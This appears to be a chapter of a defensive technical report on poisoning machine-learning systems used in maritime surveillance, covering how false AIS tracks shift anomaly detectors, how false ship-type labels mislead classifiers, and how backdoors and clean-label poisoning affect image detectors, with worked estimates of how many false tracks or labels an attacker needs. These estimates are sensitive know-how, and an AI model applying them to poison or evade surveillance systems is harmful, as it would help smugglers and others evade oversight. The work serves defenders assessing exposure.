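Once a defender has listed where false data could enter, the next task is to estimate how much of it would do harm. Ten false tracks may barely affect one anomaly detector but seriously degrade another, depending on how the detector updates its model of normal traffic, how many genuine tracks it processes, and how far illicit voyages lie beyond its alarm threshold.

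Developers have to update their detectors because shipping changes. *Anomaly detection for evolving maritime trajectories with continual learning* (Julian, Koh and Bifet, 2026) cites a 51 per cent fall in vessel traffic during the first Covid-19 lockdowns in March 2020, which a model trained on earlier data could not handle. But an attacker can use these updates to shift what the detector treats as normal, provided the false tracks change in small enough steps. Each false track is slightly unusual, but not enough to raise an alarm. Once the detector has been trained on it, a slightly more unusual track also passes as normal.

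### A detector that measures distance from the average

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how fast this can happen to about the simplest detector there is. It treats each example as a point in space, takes the average c of all its training examples, and raises an alarm when a new example x lies farther than r from that average:

‖x − c‖ > r

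The detector therefore treats any point within a distance r of the average as normal. Kloft and Laskov were considering web servers, but the same arithmetic gives a first estimate for ships if each point is a vessel's track written as a list of numbers.

If an illicit voyage lies 3r from the average, an attacker has to move the centre of the ball 2r towards it to get it accepted. The analysis assumes a strong attacker, who knows the detector and its training data and can add tracks but can't change or delete existing ones. In the journal version of the paper, Kloft and Laskov (2012) also specify that the detector learns only from tracks it accepts, and that r stays fixed, because a radius that updated itself would give the attacker something else to poison.

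The detector rejects any false track that lies more than r from its current centre. The worst case for the defender is therefore a series of accepted tracks exactly r from the centre, all in the direction of the illicit voyage. How far each one moves the centre depends on what the detector does with its older data.

If it keeps everything, the average rests on more and more tracks, and each new one counts for less. Starting from n honest tracks, the k-th false track moves the centre by r/(n + k). Adding up these steps for i false tracks gives a total shift D, measured in units of r:

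D ≤ ln(1 + i/n), and therefore i ≥ n(eᴰ − 1)

With 1,000 honest tracks, a shift of 2r takes about 1,000 × (e² − 1), or 6,389 false tracks. A shift of 3r takes about 19,000. This exponential growth, which Nelson and Joseph found in 2006, makes large shifts harder to achieve. But a detector with such a long memory is also slow to adapt to changes in honest traffic, and adapting to those changes was the reason for updating it.

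If each new track instead replaces an average one, the total stays at 1,000 and every false track moves the centre by the full r/n. The shift is then simply

D = i/n

and 2,000 false tracks are enough for 2r. Kloft and Laskov get the same result on average when the detector discards an old track at random, and they consider discarding the oldest track essentially equivalent. A maritime team does much the same when it retrains on the latest twelve months of traffic. They also tried discarding whichever old example was most similar to the new one, which sounds safer because it preserves variety. The shift still grew in a straight line, and it grew faster when more numbers described each example.

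### When honest ships keep sailing

These counts assume that only false tracks arrive. In practice honest ships keep sailing, and their tracks pull the centre back. Let v be the attacker's share of the new tracks, and suppose the centre has already moved a distance X. Each false track pushes it another r/n. Honest tracks still average out at the original centre, so each one pulls it back by X/n. The push and the pull balance when

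v·r = (1 − v)·X, and therefore X = r·v/(1 − v)

If the attacker supplies 5 per cent of new traffic, the shift settles at about 0.05r however long the attack continues. To shift the centre by 2r, the attacker would need to supply two thirds of all new traffic. With a window of 1,000 tracks and a 5 per cent share, the centre moves about 60 per cent of the way to its limit after 1,000 new tracks and 94 per cent after 3,000.

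Whether 0.05r is harmless depends on where the illicit tracks lie. In Kloft and Laskov's tests with real web traffic and 20 kinds of exploit, the exploits lay only 0.06r to 0.18r beyond the threshold. An attacker would need between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic to get them accepted, according to the formula. They then simulated an attack with a predicted requirement of 15.2 per cent, which failed at 14 per cent and succeeded at 16 per cent.

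A ship whose crew has already disguised its voyage as ordinary trade probably also lies just beyond the threshold, rather than three radii out. Evasion and poisoning can therefore work together, because a better disguise reduces how far the poisoned data must shift the detector.

The balance also has a weak point. Honest tracks pull the centre back only while the detector accepts them. As the centre moves, honest tracks on the far side fall outside the ball, the detector rejects them, and they stop counting. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a guard: if the rate of false alarms exceeds a limit α, the system restores an earlier safe version and suspends updates. The average shift then stays below

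r·[v + α(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − α)]

With a 5 per cent share and a limit of 0.5 per cent, which they judged practical for their web data, this comes to 0.058r, hardly more than before. Without the limit, an attacker who pushed the centre far enough to exclude many honest tracks could move it much faster.

### Why quiet waters are the most exposed

The term v/(1 − v) is the number of false tracks divided by the number of honest ones, so ten false tracks a month have very different effects depending on how much honest traffic an area has.

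| Honest tracks a month | Attacker's share | Eventual shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.5% | 0.005r |
| 200 | 4.8% | 0.05r |
| 20 | 33% | 0.5r |
| 5 | 67% | 2r |

The bottom row applies the formula beyond the range where it holds, since a detector whose centre had moved by 2r would reject all the honest tracks and the guard would stop the updates. But the guard is also weakest where traffic is this sparse. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent, operators should expect one false alarm in every 200 honest tracks, and at five tracks a month it would take more than three years to see that many. They would notice if every honest ship raised an alarm, but not if the false-alarm rate doubled.

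This reasoning applies to detectors that model normal behaviour separately for each area or type of ship. A single worldwide average would dilute ten false tracks among hundreds of thousands, but it would detect anomalies poorly because behaviour that is normal in a fishing ground is odd in a shipping lane. Developers are moving towards finer distinctions. In *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance*, even an ordinary autoencoder gave more relevant alarms when it used a different threshold for each combination of vessel type and navigational status. But every division leaves fewer honest tracks in each group. An archive may contain plenty of tankers but very few at anchor off one Arctic terminal.

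Julian and colleagues count a track as anomalous if no more than a fraction θ of earlier tracks came from the same type of vessel and passed through the same places in the same order. Under this definition, an attacker needs fewer false tracks to make a route look normal at a port with fewer honest tracks on record. If θ is 5 per cent and no honest ship has used the route, the attacker would need 53 false tracks at a port with 1,000 honest ones, and two at a port with 20. Julian and colleagues use this definition to generate test data, and rely on a neural network for detection because a representative set of earlier tracks is hard to assemble. They also warn that ports with little traffic may produce more false alarms, since there are fewer tracks for comparison.

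Poisoned data can shift an anomaly detector even in busy waters, because GPS spoofing affects many ships at once. False tracks could make up most of the traffic off a crowded coast, leaving few accurate tracks to offset their effect on the average.

Most real falsification probably does less harm than the formula allows, because the formula assumes that every false track has the greatest possible effect and that all of them shift the average in the same direction. A tanker that falsely broadcasts an ordinary wait at an ordinary anchorage adds a track close to the average, which barely moves it. Crews who falsify their positions for unrelated reasons also shift the average in different directions, so their effects partly cancel out. The result is best read as an upper limit on what a deliberate attacker could do to this kind of detector, not as a forecast of accidental poisoning.

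### Making the estimate

To apply the formula, a defender starts with illicit tracks that matter, either from past cases or from simulation, and measures how far beyond the threshold each one lies. If that distance is D radii, the attacker needs a share of at least

v = D/(1 + D)

The defender then counts the honest tracks added to the training data between retrainings, separately for each area and ship type.

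Suppose a suspicious transfer between two tankers lies 1.2r from the average, so D is 0.2 and the attacker needs to supply a sixth of the traffic. In an area with 60 honest tanker tracks a quarter, the attacker needs 12 false tracks a quarter, which one operator with a few ships could produce. An area with 6,000 honest tracks would require 1,200 false ones, which is realistic only for a state or for someone who can inject records into a provider's feed. Analysts can compare these numbers with the threat model to decide which areas deserve a closer look.

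The estimate is rough because it assumes a steady attack and a representative count of honest ships, and some of the tracks the defender counts as honest may already be false. It also strictly applies only to detectors that measure distance from an average. An autoencoder learns a more complicated shape, and no comparable formula gives the number of false tracks needed to change it. The defender has to add false tracks to a copy of the training data, retrain the autoencoder, and count how many known illicit tracks it then misses. Researchers have done this for industrial plants, though apparently not yet for ships.

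### Experiments on a water-treatment plant

Most of these experiments use data from the Secure Water Treatment testbed, or SWaT, a scaled-down treatment plant at a university in Singapore. Its sensors recorded seven days of normal operation and four days that included 36 attacks. In a typical attack, someone falsifies a sensor reading to show a low water level in a full tank, so the pumps keep running until the tank overflows. This resembles AIS falsification in that the detector receives only the reported values.

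The broadest and most recent test is by Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*. They trained 11 detectors on normal data only, and then retrained them on data that they had contaminated in one of three ways:

- adding records of real attacks, chosen at random, as if they were normal;
- adding the attack records that most resembled the average normal record;
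- adding small random errors to genuine normal records.

The amount of contamination ranged from 1 to 10 per cent of the clean training data. After each retraining, they reset the alarm threshold using clean, labelled data and measured performance on a clean test set. Their main measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the proportion of attacks that a detector catches with the proportion of its alarms that are correct. These are the results for seven of the detectors:

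| Detector | How it judges a record | F1 after clean training | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in rebuilding a short sequence | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Density of similar records nearby | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding a single record | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest record | 0.848 | 0.648 |
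| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a learned boundary | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis | Error after a simple linear summary | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | Ease of separating it from the rest | 0.733 | 0.000 |

The detectors that performed best on clean data were often the most vulnerable to poisoning. When random attack records made up 1 per cent of the training data, the score of the LSTM autoencoder, a neural network that reads sequences, fell from 0.881 to about 0.440. The ordinary autoencoder's score fell more gradually, to about 0.566 at 10 per cent.

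The pattern makes sense given how the detectors work. If a detector compares each new record with its closest matches, a few planted records are enough to make it accept everything similar to them. Principal component analysis summarises the whole training set, so 1 per cent of it has little influence, much as a 1 per cent share barely moves the average in Kloft and Laskov's formula. However, a detector can resist poisoning and still perform poorly. The isolation forest performed no worse after training on contaminated data, but it missed 42 per cent of attacks even after clean training, about twice as many as the LSTM autoencoder.

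Random errors did little damage to any of the detectors. For ships, this suggests that ordinary noise in reported positions matters much less than complete false voyages. Ozbek and colleagues tested only one size of error, though, and they caution that the result does not cover coordinated or persistent falsification.

The test design probably exaggerates the damage in one respect. For all the detectors except the LSTM autoencoder, the researchers split the records at random, so neighbouring seconds of the same attack could fall in both the training and test sets. A planted record could then have a near-copy among the test attacks, the kind of match that misleads a nearest-neighbour method. This may be less of an exaggeration at sea, because an operator who repeats the same deceptive voyage also produces near-copies. The test also favours the detectors by resetting their thresholds after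 every retraining with clean, labelled data, which few maritime agencies have for illicit voyages.

### Why earlier studies found poisoning harder

Six years earlier, Kravchik and Shabtai had reached a much more reassuring conclusion from the same plant in *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020). They attacked an autoencoder that its operators regularly retrain on new data, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the model. But unlike Ozbek and colleagues, they allowed only data that raised no alarm into the training set, so the attacker had to change the sensor readings gradually.

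They treated poisoning as a search problem. Write T for the existing training data, P for the poisoned data, a for the attack that the attacker wants to conceal, and w for the model's weights after training on T and P together. The attacker looks for

the P that minimises L(a, w)

where L is the model's error in reconstructing the attack. Neither the poisoned data nor clean test data may raise an alarm. This last condition makes the search much harder, because a change that hides the attack may also make normal readings look strange.

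On simple artificial signals, Kravchik and Shabtai could hide moderate attacks, but the largest of these took more poisoned samples than there were honest ones. The number needed grew almost in proportion to the size of the training set, as it does in Kloft and Laskov's formula for a fixed window. Kravchik and Shabtai then tried ten of the SWaT attacks and could hide none at full strength. When they weakened the attacks, four went undetected, but one of these needed no poisoning because the threshold was too loose, and a tighter threshold stopped it. For the other three, adding two related sensors to the model prevented the poisoning completely.

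Later the same year, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, reported that the same two search methods were effective on both artificial and real plant data, and proposed ways to reduce the danger. The emphasis differs from that of the earlier paper, which has two of the same authors, but the claims are compatible. A retrained autoencoder can be poisoned, though this is difficult when the attack is large and the model monitors several linked sensors.

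The contrast with Ozbek and colleagues comes mostly from how the false data enter the training set. In their experiment, complete attack records went in unscreened, whereas Kravchik and his co-authors required every poisoned sample to pass the detector first. A maritime team that retrains on its whole archive is closer to the first case, and one that excludes flagged tracks is closer to the second. Excluding flagged tracks slows an attacker down, but false tracks that never looked suspicious remain in the training data and have to be filtered out in other ways.

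### Backdoors and aircraft

*Backdoor Attack against One-Class Sequential Anomaly Detection Models* (Cheng and Yuan, 2024) demonstrates an attack by someone with far more access, a dishonest computing company that trains a model for a customer. The attacked detectors, Deep SVDD and OC4Seq, also measure distance from a centre, but a neural network first converts each sequence into a point and is trained to place normal sequences close together.

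One study used logs from two supercomputers, cut into sequences of 40 entries. It made 10,000 variants of 50 normal sequences by replacing up to six entries with other normal ones, and these variants made up a tenth of the training data. It also changed the training objective to place the variants near the centre of the normal data. The model learned to give little weight to the six changeable positions when it recognised the rest of the sequence. An attacker could later put abnormal entries in those positions, with the surrounding pattern acting as the trigger.

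None of the planted sequences was abnormal, so a customer who searched the training data for anomalies would have found nothing. Testing the model on clean data would not have helped much either. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, the infected model's F1 score was slightly higher than the clean model's. In the fourth, the F1 score fell from 82.6 to 79.7 per cent and the proportion of anomalies caught fell from 82.8 to 70.6 per cent, which a careful customer might have noticed.

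On one set of logs, the clean Deep SVDD model accepted almost every sequence with a single abnormal entry, but only 14 per cent of those with six, so the backdoor mattered most when sequences had more abnormal entries. A similar backdoor in ship surveillance would make a model ignore a short stretch of a voyage if the rest followed a particular pattern. A crew with a transponder couldn't create one by the same method, because it can't change the training objective, but a company that supplies trained models could.

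ADS-Bpois, a poisoning attack published in 2024, uses data much closer to AIS. It targets deep-learning anomaly detectors for ADS-B, the system aircraft use to broadcast their position, speed and heading. Like AIS, ADS-B lacks authentication, and its anomaly detectors commonly rely on prediction or reconstruction errors, as maritime ones do. The attack is therefore evidence that poisoning isn't a problem only for factories. But figures from aviation wouldn't show how many false tracks a maritime detector can tolerate, because airliners mostly follow planned routes directed by controllers, while ships wander, wait and change destination.

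### What carries over to ships

The method of the plant experiments applies to shipping better than their numbers do. A maritime team can contaminate a copy of its own archive at 1, 3, 5 and 10 per cent and see what its detector then misses. Quiet areas need separate tests, since 1 per cent of a national archive could be most of the traffic at a small port.

The protection that Kravchik and Shabtai found in related sensors is less likely to carry over to AIS. In a plant, water level and flow are physically linked, so an attacker who controls only one sensor can't make the others match it. In an AIS message, the position, speed and course all come from the same transmitter, so one sender can falsify them consistently. Adding more AIS fields to a model may therefore help little against a careful falsifier. A source that the ship doesn't control, such as radar or a satellite image, is closer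 to a second sensor.

Kravchik and Shabtai also suspected that their models resisted poisoning because a physical process gives the data a strong internal structure. Ship traffic has some structure, since a tanker can't turn on the spot or sail over land, but a ship's movements are far less constrained than a water pump's operation. Maritime detectors may therefore be easier to poison than the plant detectors were, though no one has made the comparison.

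Kloft and Laskov, like Kravchik and his co-authors, assumed an attacker who knows the model in detail, but few tanker operators would. Knowing less should make an attacker's gradual poisoning slower and more likely to raise alarms. That lack of knowledge gives less protection to a team that trains on unscreened data, because the random attack records that did so much damage in the experiment by Ozbek and colleagues required no knowledge of the model's weights.

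### Detectors that learn from every track

A team that retrains its detector at intervals can examine the new data first. Some researchers now want ship detectors to update continuously, like the detector that Kloft and Laskov analysed, whose average moves with each accepted example. Julian and colleagues built a system called CLAISA, which uses three hours of a ship's track to predict the next two and raises an alarm if the ship's actual movement differs too much from the prediction. They trained its main network on the earliest half of their data and then froze it. They also added ten small modules, called adapters, which specialise in different kinds of behaviour and change with every new input.

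On six sets of real AIS data, including data from the Gulf of Mexico and the port of Piraeus, CLAISA's average prediction error was between 0.58 and 0.72 nautical miles. It beat all eight rival models on every set, even though the researchers used the latest month of data to retrain the models not designed for continual learning. They tested anomaly detection only on artificial tracks, and the tests did not include an attacker.

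The design's frozen network can't learn from false tracks that arrive after its initial training, which probably limits how far the whole system can drift. But the adapters don't revisit earlier tracks, so only new genuine traffic can correct them, and that might take a long time for an adapter that specialises in rare behaviour. Julian and colleagues also want such systems to forget temporary patterns, such as detours around a storm. This could help a model recover from a brief burst of false data, but not from a falsified route that ships keep broadcasting for months.

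The published method has no step that withholds suspicious tracks from the adapters. In the plant experiments, a precaution of this kind forced the attacker to move slowly. An agency could add such a step, but it would have to act before each update, because a false track may otherwise have already changed the adapters by the time an analyst looks at it.

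## Estimating how false labels and hidden triggers mislead a ship classifier

Unlike an anomaly detector, a classifier also learns from labels, so a false label can corrupt it even when the track or image is accurate. False labels are easier to produce than false voyages because a crew can change the ship's declared type without changing its route. The harm depends mostly on how many honestly labelled ships behave or look the same way.

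### Where the labels come from

Developers of a track classifier can copy the declared ship type from AIS, but satellite images include no such declaration, so someone has to identify each bright spot. This is especially hard with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), satellite radar that shows ships at night and through cloud, whether or not they broadcast. The European Sentinel-1 satellites have a resolution of about 20 metres, so a ship may cover only a few pixels. As *A Survey on SAR ship classification using Deep Learning* explains, researchers therefore combine radar detections with AIS data to label the detections accurately.

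Paolo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *xView3-SAR*, released what was then by far the largest public dataset of this kind. The team, which included Global Fishing Watch and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, labelled 243,018 objects in 991 Sentinel-1 images. They doubted that a person could tell from such an image whether a vessel was a fishing boat, so they combined automatic and manual labelling:

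1. An algorithm picked out bright objects against the sea, and a neural network removed false detections and estimated each object's length.
2. A probabilistic model paired these objects with AIS reports from before and after the moment of the image.
3. For each paired vessel, the team took the type from ship registries and from a neural network that infers type and activity from a vessel's movements.
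4. Professional labellers went through 437 of the images by eye, drew a box around each object, and recorded whether it was a vessel and how sure they were.

All 437 of those images were for validation and testing, and the 554 training images have only automatic labels. Even in the test images, the fishing and non-fishing labels came from AIS reports and the movement model, and nobody judged by eye whether a vessel was fishing in any of the images. In the final test set, 63 per cent of the objects have the label "vessel", but only 17 per cent have a fishing or non-fishing label.

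An inherited error would therefore be hard to find. The winner of a 2021 competition based on the dataset achieved an F1 score of 0.84 for recognising fishing vessels, but that score measures agreement with labels derived from AIS. If the same kind of false declaration affected the labels for both the training and test images, a model that reproduced the error would score better than one that identified the ships correctly.

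Other radar datasets also depend on AIS, though not all in the same way. *OpenSARShip* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2017) matched 11,346 small radar images of ships with AIS messages. The table draws on a comparison of datasets by Paolo and colleagues, which doesn't record how many of these matches were checked by people.

| Dataset | How the makers identified ships | How they assigned types |
|---|---|---|
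| xView3-SAR, training images | Automatic detection and AIS matching | AIS, registries and a movement model |
| xView3-SAR, other images | The same, plus human labellers | AIS, registries and a movement model |
| OpenSARShip | AIS matching | AIS |
| FUSAR-Ship | Automatic AIS matching | AIS |
| LS-SSDD | Experts, who checked AIS and Google Earth where available | No types recorded |

A wrong label can reach many models because developers have few public datasets to choose from. *NASTaR* (2025), which introduces a newer dataset, still describes the public ones as limited and OpenSARShip as widely used. *FAD-SAR* (2024) used xView3-SAR, whose labels it describes as high-quality, to build a detector of fishing activity. The organisers of the xView3 competition released the code and weights of the five best models, and governments and non-profits already use tools based on the dataset. There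 is no public evidence that anyone has tampered with these datasets.

### How one false declaration spreads

Suppose a small coastal tanker broadcasts that it is a fishing vessel. If developers copy the broadcast type when labeling training data for a track classifier, the tanker's whole track becomes an example of fishing. When a radar satellite images the tanker, matching software pairs the bright spot in the image with the ship's genuine AIS position, and the image may also get the false label. An agency that uses both a track model and an image model might then treat their agreement as confirmation, although both were trained on labels from the same false broadcast.

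The xView3-SAR method could expose the false label in two ways. A registry may still list the ship as a tanker, and the movement model may identify it as one. Paolo and colleagues report that this model is 99 per cent accurate at separating fishing vessels from others. The false label is more likely to survive if the registry entry is missing or wrong, and if the ship drifts offshore in a pattern that resembles fishing. The movement model also relies on AIS positions, so it gives less protection against a ship that falsifies its track.

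Even a very accurate labelling model makes mistakes, and they do more harm when they are concentrated than when they are scattered. The xView3-SAR training images contain roughly 64,000 objects, about 36,000 of which are labelled as fishing or non-fishing. If 1% of those labels were wrong, there would be about 360 errors. These would probably do little damage if they were spread at random over European and West African waters, but 30 wrong labels on similar ships in the same area could do much more.

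False positions can cause a different error, in which the matching software pairs a vessel's report with the wrong ship. If software had paired the false North Sea report of the *Bruce C. Heezen* with one of the trawlers in the radar image, the trawler would have been labeled a naval survey ship in the training data. The difference in length should rule out that match, but length wouldn't distinguish two ships of similar size. Identity swaps, which mislabel two tracks, can also mislabel two images.

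The ship that sent the false position may also appear in another image at its real location, where no AIS report matches it. Its type then stays blank, so the training set loses a correct example, which is much less damaging than gaining a false one.

The effect of a false label on a radar model also depends on the ship's size, one of the few features still visible at 20-metre resolution. A 250-metre tanker labelled "fishing vessel" would conflict with many correctly labelled large ships. False labels are more likely to mislead the model about ships of around 50 metres, because trawlers, small tankers and coastal freighters overlap in size. Fishing crews might also declare their boats to be another type, and a model trained on enough of those labels would learn to overlook fishing boats.

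### A worked example

A track classifier's training data might include 40 loitering tracks, in which a ship slows down offshore, drifts for some hours and moves on. If two are labelled "fishing", 38 belong to other kinds of ship, and the model has no other way to tell these tracks apart, it learns that a ship moving like this has a 5 per cent chance of being a fishing vessel.

This follows from the way developers usually train classifiers, which is to minimise a penalty called cross-entropy. The penalty grows as the model gives a lower probability to the label in the data. If m out of N indistinguishable tracks have the label "fishing", and the model gives each of them a probability p of fishing, the total penalty is

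−m ln p − (N − m) ln(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = m/N, the share of tracks with that label. In the example, p is 2/40.

Now 30 more tankers loiter in the same way but declare themselves to be fishing vessels, and the developers use the declared types as training labels. The label "fishing" now appears on 32 of 70 tracks, so the model learns to assign a 46 per cent probability of fishing to a vessel that loiters this way.

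A surveillance system might compare a ship's declared type with what its movements suggest, and raise an alarm if the classifier gives the declared type a probability below 20 per cent. The original model would raise an alarm for a tanker that posed as a fishing vessel and loitered like this. It would take only eight falsely labelled tankers in the training data to stop the alarm, since 10 out of 48 is 21 per cent. In general, the number of added false labels needed to raise the share to p is

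k = (pN − m)/(1 − p)

To reach a share of 50 per cent, the attacker needs k = 36 false labels. If there were 4,000 loitering tracks instead of 40, with the same 5 per cent initially labelled as fishing, the attacker would need 750 false labels to reach 20 per cent and 3,600 to reach 50 per cent. As with anomaly detectors, the parts of the training data with the fewest examples are the easiest to corrupt.

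Ships already in the training data can do more damage than new ones. If 18 of the original tankers changed their declared type to fishing before the developers collected the labels, 20 of the 40 tracks would count as fishing. It would take 36 new tankers to reach the same share, because changing an existing label removes a correct example as well as adding a false one.

Giving the classifier more detail about each ship helps against false labels only where there are plenty of honestly labelled ships of the same kind. Suppose it also uses the ship's length and the nearest port, and only ten of the original 40 tracks resemble those of the 30 false trawlers in these respects. If none of the ten is a fishing vessel, the model learns from 30 false labels and ten correct ones, and gives similar tankers a 75 per cent chance of being fishing vessels.

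Developers often give extra weight to rare labels so that the model doesn't ignore them, but this can also increase the harm. If fishing labels counted three times as much as others, the 32 fishing labels would count as 96, and the model's estimate would rise from 46 to 72 per cent.

None of this would show up in overall accuracy, because 30 tracks are only 0.03 per cent of a training set of 100,000. A defender has to count the correctly labelled examples of each pattern that matters, work out k, and compare it with the number of ships an attacker could plausibly use. The result is approximate because neural networks also learn from neighbouring patterns. A firmer estimate requires the retraining test used for an autoencoder, with changed labels instead of added tracks.

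### Poisoned images with correct labels

Better labels would remove the problem in the worked example but wouldn't stop clean-label poisoning. The maritime experiments use a method that Shafahi, Huang and colleagues introduced in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018).

A neural network converts an image x into a list of numbers, its features f(x), and then chooses a class from those features. The attacker starts with a target image t, say of a pirate's boat, and a base image b from the class it should pass for, say a ferry. The attacker then looks for

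the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term makes the features of the new image resemble those of the boat. The second keeps the image close to the original ferry image, and β sets the balance between the two terms. Anyone who looks at the result sees a ferry and labels it as one. Training on this image leads the network to associate the boat's features with the label "ferry". When the real boat appears, the network may classify it as a ferry, and the pirate doesn't have to alter the boat or the camera's image of it.

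Lee and Lee (2023), in *Vulnerability of Clean-Label Poisoning Attack for Object Detection*, tested clean-label poisoning on a system for autonomous ships. In their scenario, pirates film a boat approaching, make a poisoned image for each frame, and publish the images as a trustworthy new dataset. A developer then trains a collision-avoidance system on it without noticing anything wrong. Lee and Lee used YOLOv5, a common object detector, and maritime video with about 178,000 labelled objects in seven classes.

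The poisoned detector misclassified the target in all 168 frames of one clip and made no such error in the 528 frames of another. Lee and Lee measured a precision of 0.992 for boats on the ordinary test set, so the detector was almost always right when it reported one. A routine test would therefore have given little warning. But successive frames look much alike, so the 168 errors are closer to one successful attack than to 168. Lee and Lee also describe their conditions as limited.

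Ingle, Patil and Pawale (2025) followed with a more elaborate version in *Adversarial Attack on Autonomous Ships Navigation Using K-Means Clustering and CAM*. They used K-means clustering, which groups images with similar features, to find kinds of object that a detector might confuse. They then used class activation mapping to find the parts of an image that most influenced the detector's output, and altered only those parts, about 12 per cent of the pixels. Twenty people rated how noticeable the changes were from 1 (imperceptible) to 5 (obvious), and the average was 1.7.

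Ingle and colleagues report that accuracy on rafts fell from 88.6 to 64.3 per cent after poisoning, while accuracy on kayaks, ferries and boats changed by two percentage points or less. These figures deserve little weight because the paper gives the share of rafts misclassified as boats as 36.1 per cent in one place and 20.7 per cent in another, and its list of object classes doesn't include rafts. Many of its other results concern evasion rather than poisoning. The study supports the general idea that people may overlook poisoned images, but adds little to Lee and Lee's evidence that the poisoning works.

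Both studies concern the cameras that an autonomous ship uses to avoid collisions. A coastguard camera on a harbour wall faces a similar task, so the danger could plausibly extend to it. The findings are harder to extend to satellite surveillance, because clean-label poisoning depends on small, precise changes to many pixels, and most vessels in xView3-SAR are under 40 metres long, or about four pixels at the dataset's ten-metre spacing. A shipowner also cannot edit the Sentinel-1 images that the European Space Agency publishes, so somebody would have to tamper with a copy that developers download from elsewhere. Results at sea may also differ, since attacks tested in the laboratory often behave differently in real conditions, as Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023) point out in *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*.

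### Hidden triggers

With a backdoor, the attacker doesn't need to know in advance which boat or scene the model should get wrong. Any input that contains the trigger will do. *DETOUR* (2026) gives a formula for the usual way of adding the trigger to some of the training images:

x′ = x·(1 − m) + t·m

Here t is the trigger pattern and m is a mask equal to 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, so the pattern replaces only that part of the picture. The attacker also changes the labels on these images, as in the 2017 patch experiment.

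The label-share calculation helps to explain why planting a hidden trigger can take few examples. If no honest image contains the trigger, every training image with it has the attacker's label, so the share of false labels is 100 per cent from the start, although the model still has to see the pattern often enough to learn it. When the pattern is a kind of loitering that honest ships also do, the training data includes some correct labels to counter the false ones.

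Research on backdoors began with classifiers, which decide what a picture shows. A detector also has to find the object, so an attacker can cause more kinds of error. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of poisoning in military object detection, lists four: the wrong class, the wrong location, too many detections, or no detection. The last is probably the worst for maritime surveillance. If a vessel has switched off its AIS and the radar detector misses it, an analyst has no reason to look for it.

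Detectors differ in how easily poisoned data can plant such a backdoor. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks* examines backdoors that make objects disappear from a detector's output. It compares one-stage detectors, which find and classify objects in a single pass, with two-stage detectors, which first select promising regions, then classify them. Two-stage detectors were harder to backdoor when the attacker could only poison the data, but attackers who controlled the training could overcome this with the same small share of poisoned images. In tests where a victim adapted a tampered model to a new task, the backdoor still worked 78 per cent of the time on average.

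The best entries in the xView3-SAR competition were generally one-stage designs, which suited small, crowded objects and a strict time limit. But these designs belong to the family that proved easier to poison in those tests. Nobody appears to have checked whether the difference holds for radar images of ships.

*BadDet+* (2026) shows how an attacker who controls a detector's training can make it misclassify or miss objects. The attack adds a penalty that suppresses the correct class whenever the trigger is present. The trigger works at different positions and sizes. The backdoor also transferred better from digitally inserted triggers to physical ones than earlier attacks did, and the detector maintained its performance on clean images.

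### Images from above

The closest published work to satellite surveillance is *OOBA* (2026), which plants backdoors in detectors for aerial and satellite photographs by poisoning their training data. One version of the attack changes an object's class, and the other shifts the box marking its position so that the detector learns to report the wrong location. The shifted box also includes more background, which helps the detector learn the backdoor when the object is tiny. This is relevant to ships because most of a maritime image is empty sea. The paper reports that the attack outperformed earlier ones on two public datasets, NWPU VHR-10 and DIOR.

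Both collections include ships among other objects, but their images are optical photographs. In a radar image, brightness depends largely on an object's shape and material, so a pattern painted on a deck would probably not appear. A physical trigger would also have to stay recognisable in a few pixels, despite radar's typical speckled noise and changes in viewing angle. An attacker could avoid these problems by inserting the trigger into the image files, but would then need access to both the training images and the images the model analyses once deployed.

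A shipowner's easiest way to mislead a radar system is therefore to make a false declaration, which requires no access to the images. Researchers have also tested this method the least. Apart from tests of altered tracks at the US Naval Postgraduate School, maritime experiments have concentrated on cameras. Researchers do not appear to have published a study measuring how many ships a radar model gets wrong after it is retrained on falsified AIS-derived labels. xView3-SAR would suit such a study because its training labels and the best competition models are public.

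## Checking reports against physics, the radio protocol and nearby ships

Defenders can check incoming reports against fixed rules, such as a tanker's maximum speed, before any model learns from them. These rules still hold when false traffic has changed what a model treats as normal. The checks use only AIS data and range from simple comparisons of a ship's last two reports to more demanding methods that need raw radio messages or the tracks of many ships at once.

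### Impossible speeds and positions

The simplest check divides the distance between two reports by the time between them. If a tanker reports two positions 100 kilometres and 40 minutes apart, its implied speed is

100 km ÷ (40/60) h = 150 km/h, or about 81 knots

No tanker sails that fast, so either a position or a time is wrong or the reports came from two different ships, though the calculation doesn't show which.

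Raymaker and colleagues set the limit at 60 knots in their study of GPS spoofing. Large commercial ships normally stay well below 30 knots, and fast patrol boats reach 35 to 45 in a sprint, so the limit rarely flags a ship that reports its position correctly. However, a ship could appear to cover 74 kilometres in those 40 minutes without exceeding it. A defender could set a lower limit for tankers, but would need to know from a reliable source that the ship is a tanker.

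Speed checks become less effective the longer a ship goes without reporting its position. A tanker sailing at 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles in a day, so after a day without reports it could plausibly reappear almost anywhere within that distance of its last reported position.

A second simple check is whether a ship's reported position is on land. Raymaker and colleagues compared positions with a map of the world's surface water and allowed a one-kilometre margin to avoid flagging ships close to shore.

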